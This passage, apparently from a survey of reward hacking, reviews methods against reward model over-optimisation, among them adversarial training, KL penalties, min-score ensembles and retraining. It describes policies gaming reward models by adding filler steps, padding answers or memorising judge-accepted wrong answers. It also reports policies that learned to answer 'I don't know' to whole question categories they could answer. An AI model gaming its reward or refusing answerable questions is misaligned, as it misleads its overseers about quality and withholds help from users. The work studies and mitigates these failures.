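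Adv-RM, the method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), trains a separate policy to find outputs that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low. Such strong disagreement suggests that the output is unlike the training data and probably bad. The method adds about 1,000 of these outputs to the training data as negatives, each paired with an ordinary answer of above-average score, and retrains the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer found such outputs.

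Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional reward model. The repaired model's score on RewardBench, a test of ordinary accuracy, rose slightly, from 83.29 to 83.99. In a synthetic experiment with a gold reward model, the repair made the best policy only a little better. Its main benefit there was that quality fell less when training went on too long, which matters because a developer without gold scores can't see exactly when to stop.

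The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Using many more than 1,000 new negatives made the policies worse, possibly because the negatives resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them. Adv-RM also misses any bad output that both reward models score highly.

REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), finds and repairs cases where a reward model scores bad answers too high or good answers too low. It starts with the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits best, since earlier work found that such pairs have the most influence on what the model learns. One policy writes new good answers for these pairs and another writes new bad ones, both guided by the reward model's own scores towards answers it misjudges. REFORM keeps a new good answer only if the reward model scores it below the pair's original bad answer,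 and a new bad answer only if it scores above the original good one.

The experiments used 7-billion-parameter reward models and two data sets about helpful and harmless answers, with 42,537 and 75,077 pairs, so the 5% comes to roughly 2,100 and 3,800 pairs. Retraining from scratch on the original and corrected pairs together worked well. The models were then tested on answers that had been padded, or in which harmful words had been repeated, misspelled or put in capitals. On average, the repaired models lost less accuracy on these altered answers than conventional ones did, and they kept their accuracy on unchanged answers.

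The labels in REFORM depend on the two policies really writing good and bad answers, and Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people check the labels. The four changes are also milder than what a policy can produce in a long training run. Adv-RM has stronger evidence on long training runs because it reports how long policies could train before their answers got worse.

### Staying close to the starting policy

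A KL penalty doesn't correct any score, but it keeps the policy nearer to outputs like those in the scorer's tests.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score at the same divergence. The penalty only made training settle earlier, so it worked like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. But removing the penalty can do obvious damage. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), policies that answered factual questions changed between 22% and 94% of their answers to new questions when the penalty was removed, and in two runs with a lenient judge, accuracy fell by half.

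How far a policy should move depends on how much data the scorer has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simple model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may diverge by K nats, the average gain in true reward is at most

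σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The two parts of the minimum have separate explanations. A policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best responses, however well it knows them. And M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so the gain can't exceed what the best relevant response among those would give.

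For example, if p is 0.01, then 300,000 comparisons support a divergence of at most 8.7 nats and a gain of at most 4.2σ. Doubling the number of comparisons raises these limits only to 9.4 nats and 4.3σ. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

In the idealised case that comes close to the limit, the reward model makes the best possible use of its data, so exceeding the budget brings no further gain but does no harm. Real reward models can be confidently wrong about outputs that were not in their training data, so exceeding the budget can lower true quality.

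To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The best gain they could reach grew roughly with √(ln M). For the smallest reward model, √(ln M) fitted about as well as ln M (R² of 0.992 against 0.990) and much better than growth proportional to M (0.571), so the results support slow growth more firmly than they support the square root. The experiments selected or reweighted up to 8,192 responses per prompt, which for best-of-n is a divergence of about 8 nats. They did not use reinforcement learning, which can move a policy further.

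### Ensembles and lowest scores

Another safeguard is to train several scorers and use the lowest of their scores. Suppose three scorers rate output A at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, and output E at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.70. E has the higher average, 0.89 against 0.85, but A wins if the lowest score is used, 0.80 against 0.70. A bad output now gets a high score only if every scorer overrates it. This can still happen if they all make the same mistake, as Xu and Denil's ensemble eventually did in the walking task.

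Bukharin and colleagues note that in earlier work, ensembles slowed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Their own measurements suggest one reason. The disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 for the outputs that Adv-RM found. Disagreement is therefore a good way to find candidates for repair, but penalising it throughout training mostly adds noise while the policy writes ordinary responses. In their comparison, policies trained with the repaired reward model were more stable than those trained with an ensemble's average, or with its average minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

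Taking the lowest score also helps within a single response when a process reward model scores each step. Reinforcement learning normally sums the step rewards. If preliminary remarks score 0.9 each, three total 2.7 and six total 5.4, so a policy can gain by adding remarks and never reaching the solution. If the reward is the lowest step score instead, it is 0.9 in both cases, and the extra remarks don't raise it.

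*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rules. With the sum, training collapsed almost at once, and policies learned to write introductory thinking without solving the problem. With the lowest score, training reached accuracy comparable to training with an answer checker in about 30% as many training steps. But taking the lowest score can favour very short responses, as it did with uPRM. Cheng and colleagues also saw policies give responses of a single step or none.

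Their best model was trained on a combination of the step scores and 10% verifiable rewards, which depend on the final answer. But the answer checker also made mistakes, and when it accepted long, highly repetitive responses as correct, training collapsed within five updates.

### Periodic retraining

Developers can also periodically label the policy's current outputs and train a new reward model on those labels. They don't have to search for errors, because the policy has already moved towards the outputs that the old model scores least reliably.

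Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that if a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is βd ln k higher than with a single stage. With the invented values used earlier, β = 0.25 and d = 4, two stages add 0.69, four add 1.39 and eight add 2.08, so each further gain of 0.69 requires twice as many reward models. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the distances add up, neither of which they tested. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but with smaller gains each round. A classifier like Xu and Denil's, which marks where a reward model is reliable, might show when to retrain it.

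### What a policy inherits from a judge's errors

In 814 training runs, Yue and Vance compared two kinds of judge error, accepting bad outputs and rejecting good ones. Policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only when the judge was more than 50% likely to accept the answer.

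The policy memorised wrong answers that its judge accepted on individual training questions, and these mostly did not help it on other questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

The effect of wrong rejections spread much further when they were concentrated on one kind of question. Among the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. A strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the policy responded "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 other questions of this kind that it had known the answer to, none of which were in the training set. It still answered almost all questions about present-day capitals.

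To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 answers. The table shows how many known capitals of former states each policy then refused to name.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 15% |
| Four | 85% | 41% |
| All | 97% | 76% |

Four wrong verdicts in 750 were enough to make Llama refuse most of the questions in a category. The policies could still name the capitals. When the researchers blocked the phrase "I don't know", Llama correctly answered 95% of the questions about former capitals that it had refused.

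Whether an error spreads seems to depend on whether a policy can identify the situation without having the correct answer. The question is enough to identify Yugoslavia as a former state, but a wrongly rewarded fact about one country doesn't indicate what the judge would accept for another. A policy can also reuse the form of an answer on any question. In all eight runs that tested for this, a judge that favoured long answers led policies to write longer answers to new questions. This fits the collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw, because a content-free answer has the same form whatever the question.

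At its normal threshold, the judge in the example accepted 70 to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and policies trained with it never learned to say "I don't know". Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until it accepted 35%. The judge then rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic even though it gave that answer a 0.96 probability of being correct. Even at milder settings, where the judges accepted as many answers as an answer key would, Llama still lost 38 to 42% of the former capitals with two of the four judges.

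A panel of judges didn't help, because when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too. Policies trained with a majority vote of five judges still lost 85 to 95% of the category. Answer keys can cause similar damage. On one data set, the key accepted only a few wordings and rejected 37 to 39% of correct answers, across all kinds of question. Four of the six Qwen policies trained with it ended up answering "I don't know" to every question.

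A policy can also learn when to abstain, using how often its own answers agree. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy. They rewarded the most common answer if at least 20 agreed, and "I don't know" otherwise. On a 100-point scale, this scored within 0.2 points of training with the answer key across six combinations of policy and data set, and the policies kept about nine in ten of the former capitals. It did worse for a policy that was often confidently wrong, so choosing the cut-off still requires a small labelled sample.

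These experiments used short answers, and "I don't know" gave the policies a safe alternative to answering, so a judge's wrong rejections may have different effects on essays or code. For factual questions, neither overall accuracy nor the overall rate of "I don't know" revealed the lost category. Before training, developers can have the judge score answers known to be correct and count its rejections for each kind of question. After training, they can count the policy's refusals the same way.
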